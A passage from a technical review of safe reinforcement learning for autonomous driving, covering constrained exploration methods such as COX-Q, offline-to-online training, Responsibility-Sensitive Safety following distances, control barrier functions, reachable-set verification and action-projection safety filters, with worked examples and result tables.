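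Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, add a cost limit to this idea. Their method, COX-Q, is off-policy, which means that it can reuse transitions collected by earlier versions of the policy. While the predicted cost is within the limit, it explores in whatever direction raises the reward. Above the limit, it starts from

reward gradient − λ × cost gradient

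where each gradient gives the effect of a small change in the action, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. It then checks that a step in this direction would neither lower the estimated reward nor raise the estimated cost. If the direction fails either check, COX-Q uses the nearest direction that passes both.

Suppose one more unit of acceleration raises the estimated reward by 2 and the cost by 1, while one more unit of steering to the left raises the reward by 1 and lowers the cost by 1. The reward gradient is (2, 1) and the cost gradient is (1, −1). With λ = 0.2, the combined direction is (1.8, 1.2). The cost would rise at a rate of 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, so the two goals conflict. COX-Q subtracts the part that raises the cost:

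(1.8, 1.2) − (0.6 / 2) × (1, −1) = (1.5, 1.5)

The 2 is the squared length of the cost gradient. The example assumes that the policy varies both controls equally; the full formula adjusts for differences. The car accelerates a little less and steers a little more, so the estimated cost stays level while the reward still rises. If λ were 10, the combined direction would be (−8, 11), which lowers the reward. COX-Q would correct that too, so a large λ doesn't push the car towards barely moving when it explores.

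A second rule sets the length of the step. If the step would raise the predicted cost, its length can be at most

(limit − predicted cost) / (rate at which the cost rises)

If the limit is 0.10, the predicted cost is 0.06 and the cost rises by 0.02 per unit of step, the car can take a step of at most 2, even if the usual maximum is 6. If the predicted cost is already over the limit, the step length is zero unless the step lowers the cost. The direction rule uses an optimistic cost estimate, while the length rule uses an average one. So when the predicted cost is over the limit, a corrected direction like the one above, which doesn't change the optimistic estimate, leads to a step only if it lowers the average estimate.

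### What COX-Q cost in training

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in SMARTS, a driving simulator, on three tasks: overtaking a slow vehicle on a highway, and turning left at an intersection and at a T-junction, both without traffic lights. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side each incurred a safety cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01. Because the limit was so close to zero, the policy counted as over it throughout training.

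The table compares COX-Q with four other methods. CPPOPID and SACLag adjust a Lagrange multiplier, and CAL also uses cautious cost estimates. TQC-ORAC explores optimistically with the same type of critics as COX-Q but without COX-Q's rule for conflicting gradients. Unsafe events are collisions and road departures over 512,000 training steps, and the test figures are collisions in 2,000 drives.

| Method | Unsafe events in training: overtaking | Intersection | T-junction | Test collisions: overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
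|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 3,697 | 4,969 | 5,513 | 331 | 183 | 195 |
| SACLag | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 | 194 | 33 | 55 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 | 186 | 23 | 36 |
| TQC-ORAC | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 | 97 | 18 | 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 | 99 | 12 | 21 |

The comparison with TQC-ORAC is the best evidence for the new exploration rule. COX-Q had fewer than half as many unsafe events as TQC-ORAC in training. In testing, it collided about as often in overtaking and less often in the other two tasks. TQC-ORAC also ran out of time in 887 of its 2,000 overtaking tests, while COX-Q never did.

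CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three tasks. Across the three, COX-Q had 624 more than CAL, but 115 fewer collisions and road departures in 6,000 test drives. At those rates, the trained COX-Q policy would need about 33,000 drives to prevent as many accidents as its extra exploration caused. Those extra accidents are easy to accept in a simulator. Each method had only one training run on these tasks, so methods with similar results could rank differently in another run.

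None of these methods was safe enough to train on a road. The car chose an action every quarter of a second, so the three COX-Q runs amount to about 107 hours of driving, with an unsafe event roughly every 84 seconds. COX-Q can control cost only as well as its critics can predict it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this control is weak early in training, when the critics have been trained on little data.

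They also describe design choices that didn't work. When leaving the road had a lower cost than a collision, the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding the other vehicle. Using time to collision as a cost sped up early learning but gave worse final results. If an unsafe event didn't end the drive, the car could stay off the road for a long time, filling the stored data with useless transitions.

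### Predicting how soon a violation will come

COX-Q's cost critic reduces future danger to one number. Keswani and Bhattacharyya instead give the policy an estimate of how soon a violation is likely. They use SRPL, an existing framework that trains a separate network on data from the policy's own driving.

After each drive, a program works backwards and labels every state with the number of steps until the next violation, up to 60. It groups these numbers into pairs. If the car crashes at step 80, the state at step 50 is 30 steps away and goes into group 15 (counting from zero). The state at step 10 is 70 steps away and goes into the last group, along with states from drives that had no violation. The network learns to predict a probability for each of the 30 groups, and the policy receives these probabilities alongside its usual observations.

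The prediction reflects how the policy has been driving, so it differs from the feasible region. If the car usually crashes from a state, the predicted time is short even if braking would have prevented the crash. The network also trains on drives from all stages of learning, so early crashes by a much worse policy could make its later predictions too pessimistic.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya added the predictions to five constrained learning methods, trained them on 5,000 scenarios from each dataset in MetaDrive, and tested the finished policies on 1,000 others. Each arrow runs from the method alone to the method with predictions.

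| Method | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

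Cost fell in seven of the ten comparisons and success rose in six, but both improved in only four. PPO-Lagrangian clearly improved on Waymo. On nuPlan, TRPO-PID reached its destination more often, but its cost doubled. Its off-road rate fell from 48% to 20%, so the added cost probably came from collisions, although the study doesn't report these separately. OnCRPO got worse on both measures on nuPlan.

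"Success" here means reaching the destination, regardless of how the car drove on the way. CPO without predictions succeeded in 88% of the Waymo scenarios and left the road in 16%, so it did both in at least 4%. Even the lowest cost in the table, 1.15, is about seven times the cost of the replayed human drives on Waymo and 16 times their cost on nuPlan.

The study's significance tests compare the same 1,000 scenarios with and without predictions. They don't measure how much the results would change if the team retrained the policies, which matters when the effect varies this much between methods. These costs also come from finished policies, so they don't show how many crashes the predictions prevented during training.

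The predictions seem more useful when the car's sensors are unreliable. A small amount of random noise in the simulated laser readings raised CPO's cost from about 2 to more than 10, but with predictions the cost stayed below 3. Results were mixed again when methods trained on one dataset were tested on the other. CPO with predictions had a lower cost on nuPlan when trained on Waymo (0.86) than when trained on nuPlan itself (1.33). But adding predictions to TRPO-PID trained on nuPlan raised its cost on Waymo from 2.95 to 5.43. Keswani and Bhattacharyya consider the prediction network's 52 milliseconds per step a minimal delay, but that is about half the time available to a car that makes ten decisions a second.

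GTR2L makes a prediction that depends on what the car does next. Several copies of a learned model predict the next traffic scene and its cost for a proposed action, taking some account of how other drivers would respond. The method combines the two sources of concern in one score:

risk = 0.9 × predicted cost + 0.1 × uncertainty

An action with a predicted cost of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5 has a risk of 0.23. Training increases the penalty on risk whenever the average risk exceeds 0.5. The model predicts fewer steps ahead when uncertainty is high, because errors build up with each step.

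GTR2L collided an average of 94 times during training across seven simulated traffic settings, compared with 221 for SAC and 101 for FNI-RL, an earlier method that also uses a learned model. Its final collision rate was 4%, compared with 12% for SAC and 7% for FNI-RL. GTR2L's lower average than FNI-RL during training came mostly from one long route, and FNI-RL had fewer training collisions in four of the seven settings. Hu and colleagues ran these experiments entirely in simulation, where 94 crashes are acceptable.

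### Letting an expert advise or take over

When a car explores on a real road, a safety driver usually sits ready to take the controls. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2019) used this arrangement while a car learned to follow a lane using a single camera. The reward was the distance the car covered before the driver intervened. The car learned to follow a 250-metre stretch of road in a handful of training episodes, all driven by the real car.

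A safety driver has time to react when a slow car drifts towards the verge, but may have less than a second in a motorway merge. They also have to guess whether the policy was about to correct itself. If they brake just before the car would have braked on its own, the learner is penalised for a safe plan. Constant supervision is also expensive. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel et al., 2026) replaces the human with a program that the learner can query for help.

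Their learner predicts a range of possible returns for each action, using several network heads trained on different samples of past driving. It asks for advice when the heads disagree about the current state, which suggests that the car has little experience of it, or when the poor outcomes predicted for the chosen action vary widely, which suggests that the action is risky. An occluded junction can meet the second condition even after thousands of visits.

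The learner compares each kind of uncertainty with recent values of the same kind. If the threshold is the 90th percentile, for example, it asks for help when the current value is higher than 90% of those values. This avoids choosing a fixed threshold before training, when nobody knows how large the uncertainties will be. However, the learner can't use a relative threshold to detect a long period in which everything is dangerous, because it asks for help at about the same rate whether uncertainty stays high or stays low.

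Once the car requests help, it follows the expert for five steps and then can't request help again for the next five. This lets it experience a whole manoeuvre, such as slowing down for a gap and then crossing, instead of a single correction. The learner stores the expert's transitions with its own and scores them with the same reward, so it can still learn to do better than the expert.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested this in CARLA at junctions that had no traffic lights and that the policy hadn't seen in training. The policy controlled only the acceleration. The expert, available only during training, was CARLA's traffic controller, which has access to the exact position of every vehicle.

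With advice allowed for up to half of the training steps, success rose from 67% to 74% in fairly dense traffic and from 55% to 61% in the densest. Asking for advice one step at a time gave almost no improvement. Raising the budget to 75% of training made the policy worse than it was with no advice, with success falling to 64% and 47%. This was probably because the learner had too little practice in the awkward situations that its own driving creates, which is also a weakness of cloned policies. Letting the learner stop following the expert early, once it was confident that its own action was better, raised success at the 75% budget to 72% and 59%.

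The gains are small compared with the variation in the results, which was about five percentage points either way across three training runs with three evaluations each. The study also reports only how the finished policies drove. The expert may well have prevented crashes during training, as intended, but the results don't include a count.

### Rewarding novelty only for plans that pass a safety score

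Takeovers and cost limits hold exploration back. *ExploreVLA* encourages it, but only for plans that already score well. Its model receives images from a front camera and predicts both a trajectory and what the camera would see along it. If the predicted images are very uncertain, the model has probably seen few similar drives, so the plan counts as novel. The reward is

score + λ × novelty, if the score is above a threshold

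score alone, otherwise

The score is NAVSIM's measure of driving quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ now sets the size of the bonus. Suppose λ is 0.3. An ordinary plan with a score of 0.92 and a novelty of 0.1 has a reward of 0.95. A riskier plan has a score of 0.70 and a novelty of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, it receives the bonus and its reward is 0.94, nearly as high as the ordinary plan's. With a threshold of 0.9, it receives no bonus and its reward is only 0.70. Training compares several plans for the same scene and makes those with higher rewards more likely, so the lower threshold would do little to discourage the risky plan.

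The low thresholds in the experiments failed to do this. After imitation training, about 99% of the model's plans already scored above 0.6, so a threshold of 0.6 withheld the bonus from only about 1% of them. Thresholds of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 gave almost identical final scores of 90.25, 90.21 and 90.22 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 0.9 gave 90.36.

The novelty bonus added only 0.17 points, since reinforcement learning with the ordinary NAVSIM score alone raised the result from 88.50 to 90.19. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions was essentially unchanged, at 98.82 without the bonus and 98.81 with it. Without repeated training runs, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

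The novelty measure also favours changes in direction over changes in speed. In 1,000 straight-driving scenes, changing the car's direction had an average novelty of 0.29, compared with 0.04 for changing its speed, even though the speed changes moved the trajectory further from the human's. Training with this measure therefore encourages trying a new path around an obstacle more than braking at a new moment.

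*ExploreVLA* tries out trajectories in recorded scenes rather than collecting new driving experience, so the car never has to recover from the consequences. The team names this as a limitation and plans to add training in which the policy's actions determine what it encounters next.

### Starting offline and continuing online

Training a policy on recorded driving first can prevent some of the worst early mistakes of online learning, such as crashing into a stopped lorry before the policy has learned to brake. In offline-to-online fine-tuning, an engineer first trains a policy and critic on a driving log. The policy then drives, and training continues on the new transitions, often mixed with the old ones.

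Performance can still drop when training moves online, partly because of the pessimism that made the offline stage work. Suppose easing off early for the lorry has a true value of 7, but a conservative critic estimates it at 4. Once online, the car tries braking late and learns that its true value is 5. Late braking now has the higher estimate, so the policy switches to it even though it is the worse action. The policy switches back only after the car has eased off early often enough to correct that estimate too.

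Drops in performance are more dangerous when the critic overrates an action. If it still gives swerving a value of 9 and the engineer removes the constraint that kept the policy close to the data, the car may swerve into the barrier before the estimate falls. The policy also begins to reach situations that no recorded driver was in, for which the critic has no data. Keeping some recorded transitions in each training batch and relaxing the constraint gradually should make the change less abrupt, though the car eventually has to try actions that the log doesn't contain.

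*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used both measures, with demonstrations from a simple rule-based controller instead of human recordings. In its scenario, a slow vehicle is ahead of the ego vehicle and another in the next lane blocks the way past. The ego vehicle has to slow down, move in behind the second vehicle and then overtake. This manoeuvre loses reward at first, so an ordinary learner has little incentive to keep trying it.

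The team recorded 200 drives with the controller, which always escaped but drove slowly. At the start of training, 60% of each batch came from these drives, and the share fell to zero over the first 1,000 episodes. A penalty kept the new policy close to the controller early on and weakened over time. Each demonstrated action also earned a bonus reward of 2, about twice the maximum reward for a normal step.

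| Method | Escaped | Average total reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | 100% | 24.7 | 0% |
| SAC | 0% | 21.3 | 0% |
| CQL, trained on the controller's drives | 0% | 23.1 | 0% |
| SAC with the penalty only | 0% | 26.8 | 0% |
| SAC with the demonstrations only | 100% | 36.7 | 5% |
| SAC with both | 100% | 44.9 | 0% |

The full method learned the controller's manoeuvre and then drove faster than the controller. With demonstrations alone, the car could escape but had a 5% collision rate. Adding the penalty eliminated these collisions. A mediocre controller can therefore be useful for training, as long as its influence fades.

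CQL's result is strange, and it is weaker evidence about offline learning than it seems. Zhang and colleagues attribute its failure to the way it discourages actions outside the data. But every drive in its data escaped, so staying close to those actions should have helped. The discount factor may have contributed. At 0.8, with two decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away is worth only about 1% of its full value, which makes staying behind the slow vehicle look reasonable. The bonus for demonstrated actions helped the full method overcome this.

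The experiment mixed demonstrations with online driving from the first episode, so the results show the benefit of a guided start but don't measure any drop in performance when a finished offline policy goes online. Testing also used the same simulated scenario as training.

### Could simulation replace recorded driving?

If a simulator can supply unlimited driving, including crashes, an engineer might skip offline learning altogether, along with its penalties for unfamiliar actions.

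Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) make a good case for this in *CaRL*. They trained a planner by ordinary reinforcement learning on one machine with eight GPUs, using 300 million samples in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan. At ten steps a second, the nuPlan training equals about 14,000 hours of driving, about 24 times the length of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The reward was mainly the share of the route completed, and violations reduced it or ended the episode.

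On nuPlan's Val14 test set, CaRL scored 91.3 when other cars replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the traffic around them. The offline policy ICDP tied with CaRL in replayed traffic but scored more than six points lower in reactive traffic, where training with reactive cars ought to help. The systems also differ in other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of training online rather than offline.

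CaRL receives the positions of other road users and the layout of the road directly, so the simulator doesn't have to produce camera images. An end-to-end policy needs those images, and having to render them was one of Noguchi and Yamamoto's main reasons for training offline. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that rendering them is feasible for some teams. They reconstructed real scenes from recordings with 3D Gaussian splatting, a fast rendering technique, and trained a camera-based policy in them by trial and error. Its collision rate was about a third that of policies trained by imitation.

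*RAD* still relies on recorded driving, though. Its scenes come from real recordings, its policy starts with imitation, and a cloning term then keeps the policy close to human driving. Other road users replay their recorded movements, so the car can practise recovering from its own errors but can't learn how people would respond to those errors.

Unrealistic traffic is a harder problem than rendering, because faster computers don't solve it. *ExploreVLA* says that no existing simulator faithfully captures the consequences of a planned trajectory. Li and colleagues found that traffic vehicles in SMARTS change lanes instantly, without indicating or drifting across first, which made collisions hard to avoid in the overtaking task. COX-Q crashed in 5% of those tests, compared with about 1% at the junctions. A policy trained in SMARTS can't learn the warning signs that human drivers rely on.

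Errors in the other direction are probably worse for safety. Suppose every simulated driver brakes when the ego vehicle cuts in, but one real driver in ten doesn't. The policy will learn to cut in often, because training rewards any behaviour that succeeds in the simulator, even if it succeeds only because of a simulator error. This is much like extrapolation error, except that more simulated driving only reinforces the mistake. A policy trained among nuPlan's rule-following cars could come to depend on their behaviour, as the rule-based planner PDM-Closed seems to.

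Simulation seems better for learning from crashes and recoveries, which logs of human driving rarely contain. Those logs are still better evidence of how people drive, and a realistic simulator needs that evidence as much as an offline learner does. A fair test would use the same logs to train the same network both in simulation and offline, then compare the two policies in traffic that neither has encountered.

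## Checking each planned motion before it is carried out

A policy trained in simulation or on recordings can still propose a dangerous motion, especially in situations its training didn't cover. A safety filter checks each proposed motion against an explicit condition, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, and changes any motion that fails. The condition comes from the physics of braking and stated assumptions about other drivers, so it doesn't depend on a critic's estimates, unlike the feasible regions that FISOR and FOCAL learn from data.

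### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such conditions from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others, because no car can rule out every crash. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. Their rules cover cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and avoiding other people's accidents, and the simplest is not to hit anyone from behind.

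In the worst case for that rule, the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the ego vehicle is still accelerating. Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration b takes a distance of v² / 2b, so there are three distances to calculate:

- During its response time ρ, the ego vehicle accelerates at a and covers vρ + ½aρ².
- It is now travelling at v + aρ. It brakes at b and needs another (v + aρ)² / 2b to stop.
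- The lead car, which was travelling at v_lead, brakes at b_lead and stops within v_lead² / 2b_lead.

The ego vehicle must not use up the gap, so the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v_lead² / 2b_lead

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the ego vehicle may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². It can count on braking at 4 m/s², and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The gap is then 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the ego vehicle can also count on 8 m/s², the 57.8 becomes 28.9 and the gap shrinks to about 14 metres.

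Other assumptions give other answers for the same two cars:

| Ego vehicle's braking | Lead car's braking | Response time | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 18 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 43 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1 s | 63 m |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 0.5 s | 68 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a high value for the lead car's braking covers more real emergencies but makes the self-driving car drive very defensively. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

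The formula can also underestimate the safe gap, because its proof assumes that the lead car brakes harder than the ego vehicle, so that the gap is smallest once both have stopped. If the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² and the lead car only at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe gap of zero. The cars would need about 2.4 metres, because the ego vehicle closes in before its stronger brakes take effect.

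When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a "proper response", in which the ego vehicle, after its response time, must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. With several cars nearby, a program can calculate the highest permitted acceleration for each one and apply the lowest. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for another car approaching from behind, so the rules can't require braking and accelerating at once.

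*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars following the rules don't collide in the direction of travel. The proof doesn't cover sideways movement, including lane changes.

### Limiting how fast a margin shrinks

RSS leaves the policy free until the gap reaches the limit, and then demands firm braking. A control barrier function usually intervenes earlier and more gently. It is a function h of the current state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. As Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, explain, the purpose is to make the safe set "forward invariant", which means that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The basic condition is

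rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. The margin h can shrink quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate falls to zero as h approaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, describes safety in this sense as the "dual" of the stability that Lyapunov functions are used to establish.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind a car travelling at 15. The designer wants a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, so h is the gap minus 1.8 times the ego vehicle's speed:

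h = 40 − 1.8 × 20 = 4

The gap is closing at 5 metres per second, and accelerating at a raises the required gap by 1.8a metres every second. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition is

15 − 20 − 1.8a ≥ −0.5 × 4

so a can be at most −1.67 m/s². If the policy asks to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 1.67 instead. If the policy asks to brake at 3, the filter leaves the action unchanged. With steering as well as acceleration, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, usually a quadratic programme, to find the permitted action closest to the one requested.

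The choice of α matters as much as the braking values do in RSS. With α = 0.2, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 2.3 m/s², and with α = 1, at only 0.6 m/s². For the same two cars, RSS requires a gap of 54 metres if the ego vehicle can reliably brake at 4 m/s², so the vehicle would have to brake at 4 m/s² or more. If it can reliably brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is 25 metres and RSS does not restrict the policy's action.

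### When no permitted action is left

Suppose the car comes round a bend at 20 metres per second and first sees the broken-down lorry 40 metres ahead. The margin is again 4, but the lorry is stationary, so the condition becomes −20 − 1.8a ≥ −2. The car would have to brake at 10 m/s², but it can brake at no more than 8, so no available action satisfies the condition. Full braking would still stop the car within 25 metres.

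The 1.8-second rule can also make the opposite error. At 30 metres per second, it accepts a gap of 54 metres to the lorry, but the car needs 56 metres to stop, so the function h counts a state as safe when a crash is already unavoidable. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) call such a function a candidate barrier. It is valid only if every state it counts as safe has at least one permitted action within the vehicle's limits. They point out that no general method produces valid barriers for vehicles with limited controls, and that researchers often use candidate barriers anyway.

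Both errors arise because the condition covers only the next step. Planning methods based on reachable sets avoid them by keeping a complete stopping manoeuvre available at all times.

### Enclosing every legal movement

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given time. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it will have moved between 11 and 16.5 metres after one second. By three seconds, it could have stopped after 14 metres or travelled as far as 58.5 metres. The ego vehicle's plan must avoid the whole range.

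Calculating these sets exactly takes a lot of computation. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with experiments, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) report that one exact method is impractical for systems with more than four state variables. Planners therefore use simpler shapes that are certain to enclose the true set, but this rules out some space that is actually free.

Planners include only other drivers' legal behaviour in the sets. If the sets included everything physically possible, the car in the next lane could always swerve across, and the ego vehicle could hardly move. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a version that leaves out any behaviour that would make the other driver solely responsible for a crash. The check therefore guarantees that the ego vehicle won't cause a collision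 in the next one or two seconds.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies this approach to driving decisions made by a large language model. It uses the most likely paths of other road users to discard plans that break traffic rules, and the reachable sets to determine which positions are forbidden. At the same time, it calculates a fail-safe plan that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

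A car can't verify an entire trip in advance, but it can always keep one verified stop in reserve. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) does this by induction:

1. The car starts with a stopping manoeuvre that it has already verified.
2. The planner proposes a motion for the next short interval, followed by a new stopping manoeuvre.
3. If both avoid the reachable sets, the car carries out the motion and keeps the new stop in reserve.
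4. If not, the planner adjusts the proposal. If nothing passes, the car carries out the stop it verified earlier.

The designer must choose how hard the reserve stop may brake. Suppose the slower car in the earlier example, 40 metres ahead, starts braking fully now. If the reserve stop brakes at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle can hold its speed for only another 0.2 seconds before it must brake. At 8 m/s², it can wait about 1.5 seconds. A gentle stop is more comfortable but takes longer, so the planner has to look further ahead, where the sets are much larger. The 2018 study used 4 m/s² as a compromise.

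### A barrier with a stop in reserve

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee combine the gradual correction that a barrier provides with a reserve stop. Their margin is the smallest clearance that would remain if every vehicle began braking now and continued along its route until it stopped. For the lorry first seen at 40 metres, full braking takes 25 metres, so the margin is 15 metres.

Suppose the filter lets the margin shrink by at most a tenth in each step of 0.1 seconds, so a margin of 15 metres can fall no lower than 13.5. Holding a speed of 20 metres per second would leave a margin of only 13 metres, but braking at 2 m/s² is just enough to stay within the limit. The car therefore slows down gently, whereas under the earlier barrier no action was permitted at all. With this filter, at least one action is always permitted, because full braking keeps the margin at 15 metres. Control engineers call this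 property recursive feasibility.

The method also uses the vehicles' true rectangular shapes, whereas many barrier filters treat them as discs. A disc around a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has a diameter of about 4.8 metres, which is wider than most lanes. Some filters use several smaller circles, but these still cover space outside the car.

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on policies trained by reinforcement learning for groups of connected vehicles, using maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection. The filter prevented all the collisions that the policies caused on their own. With other filters, vehicles collided, lost their safety guarantee or resorted to full braking far more often. Xu and colleagues also compared the filtered policies with recorded roundabout traffic, in which 1,264 human-driven vehicles covered 115 kilometres. The filtered policies caused no collisions,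 and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

This is good evidence that a filter needn't make traffic slow, but much weaker evidence about crash rates. Each vehicle covered an average of 91 metres, and 115 kilometres without a collision is statistically compatible with a rate as high as one every 38 kilometres. The proof also depends on two conditions that ordinary traffic doesn't meet: all the vehicles must cooperate and share their positions and routes by radio without delay, and any vehicle that joins later must do so in a state from which everyone can still stop safely.

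### Replacing, projecting and masking

A filter that finds an unsafe action has to decide what the car does instead. Krasowski and colleagues divide the methods into three groups. In the car-following example, the permitted accelerations run from −8 to −1.67 m/s². If the policy asks for +1, they respond as follows:

| Method | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Replacement with a fail-safe action | Brakes at 8, if full braking is the prepared fail-safe |
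| Replacement with a random safe action | Brakes at any rate between 1.67 and 8 |
| Projection | Brakes at 1.67, the permitted action closest to the request |
| Masking | Never receives the request, because the policy can choose only permitted actions |

Masking is simplest when the policy chooses from a list of actions. Suppose it gives probabilities of 50% to accelerating at 1 m/s², 30% to holding speed, 15% to braking at 2 m/s² and 5% to braking at 6 m/s². The mask removes the first two options and rescales the remaining probabilities, so the car has a 75% probability of braking at 2 m/s² and a 25% probability of braking at 6 m/s².

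Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues map the policy's full range of actions onto the permitted range, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same midpoint. If the car's full range is −8 to 3 m/s², the midpoint is −2.5 m/s², and only the part of the permitted range from −3.33 to −1.67 m/s² is usable. The mask would then forbid braking harder than 3.33 m/s², even though harder braking can be necessary to avoid a collision.

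The team compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. Every filtered learner stayed safe throughout training, while the unfiltered ones kept breaking the limits even after their performance levelled off. Replacement achieved the highest average reward on the drone task and intervened least. Projection intervened more often and sometimes failed because tiny numerical errors left the optimisation problem without a solution.

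Projection also tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set, so the next step has fewer permitted actions. Random replacement spreads the learner's experience across the whole set. That helps a drone explore in simulation, but a car that brakes at a random rate between 1.67 and 8 m/s² would alarm its passengers and the drivers behind it. For a car in use, projection seems the better choice, with a fail-safe stop if it finds no solution. Neither of the team's tasks involved traffic, so the results don't show which method trains the best driver.

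### What the critic learns from a corrected action

When the policy asks for +1 and the car brakes at 1.67, the stored transition can contain either action. Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording it:

- the requested action, with the reward that the car actually received;
- the requested action, with a penalty subtracted from the reward;
- the executed action, with the reward that the car actually received;
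- two transitions, one with the requested action and a penalty, and one with the executed action.

Storing the requested action with a penalty gave the best rewards and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. Storing the executed action helped with projection but not with replacement, which changes the action more. Krasowski and colleagues recommend storing the executed action only for off-policy methods, because it didn't come from the policy and on-policy algorithms need to learn from the current policy's own choices.

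The penalty helps because a filter replaces different unsafe actions with the same safe one. Requests for +1, 0 and −1 m/s² all lead to braking at 1.67 m/s², so they produce the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. An accurate critic gives all three requests the same value. Its estimates are therefore flat across the forbidden range, which they call a "flat-lining critic", and the policy gets no signal to move back towards safe actions.

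A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the signal. If the penalty is 0.1 times the squared correction, requests of +1, 0 and −1 incur penalties of 0.71, 0.28 and 0.04, so the policy receives more reward as its requests get closer to the permitted range. Without a penalty, the policy may keep relying on the filter, and would then be dangerous if the filter failed or an engineer removed it.

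Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including a projection filter in training. The filter can be part of the environment, in which case the critic estimates the value of requested actions, or it can be the last layer of the policy, in which case the critic estimates the value of executed actions only. In theory, both can achieve the same best result. But aliasing also affects the filter layer. Changing a forbidden request slightly in some directions doesn't change the executed action, so no training signal passes back through the layer in those directions. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was a policy layer, although with suitable penalties this design could match or beat the other.

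Projection also causes a problem for Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the critic gives accelerating a value of 9, braking at 1.67 a value of 3, and braking at 4 a value of 5. If the policy chooses to accelerate, projection replaces that with braking at 1.67, even though braking at 4 is also permitted and has a higher value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, but that a simple change to the method fixes this. Masking avoids the problem by taking the maximum only over permitted actions, both when the car drives and when the critic calculates its targets.

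### Adding a filter to an offline policy

An offline policy usually runs with a safety filter only after training. If the filter brakes hard in fast traffic, for example, the policy has to continue from a low speed that is rare in the recorded data for such traffic.

The recordings can also come from a car that had its own filter. If the log stores the actions requested before filtering, the critic will learn that accelerating towards a slow car is harmless, because the filter braked every time. A policy trained on that log would be unsafe in a car without the same filter. Storing the executed actions avoids this.

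A filter could also help during offline training. In the lorry example, a program given the barrier's position could exclude the overrated swerve from the critic's targets. Unlike BCQ, it would keep the swerve if the hard shoulder were empty. The idea is reasonable but not an established method, and Krasowski and colleagues leave detailed advice on combining provable safety with offline learning to future research.

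### Filters and related methods in driving tests

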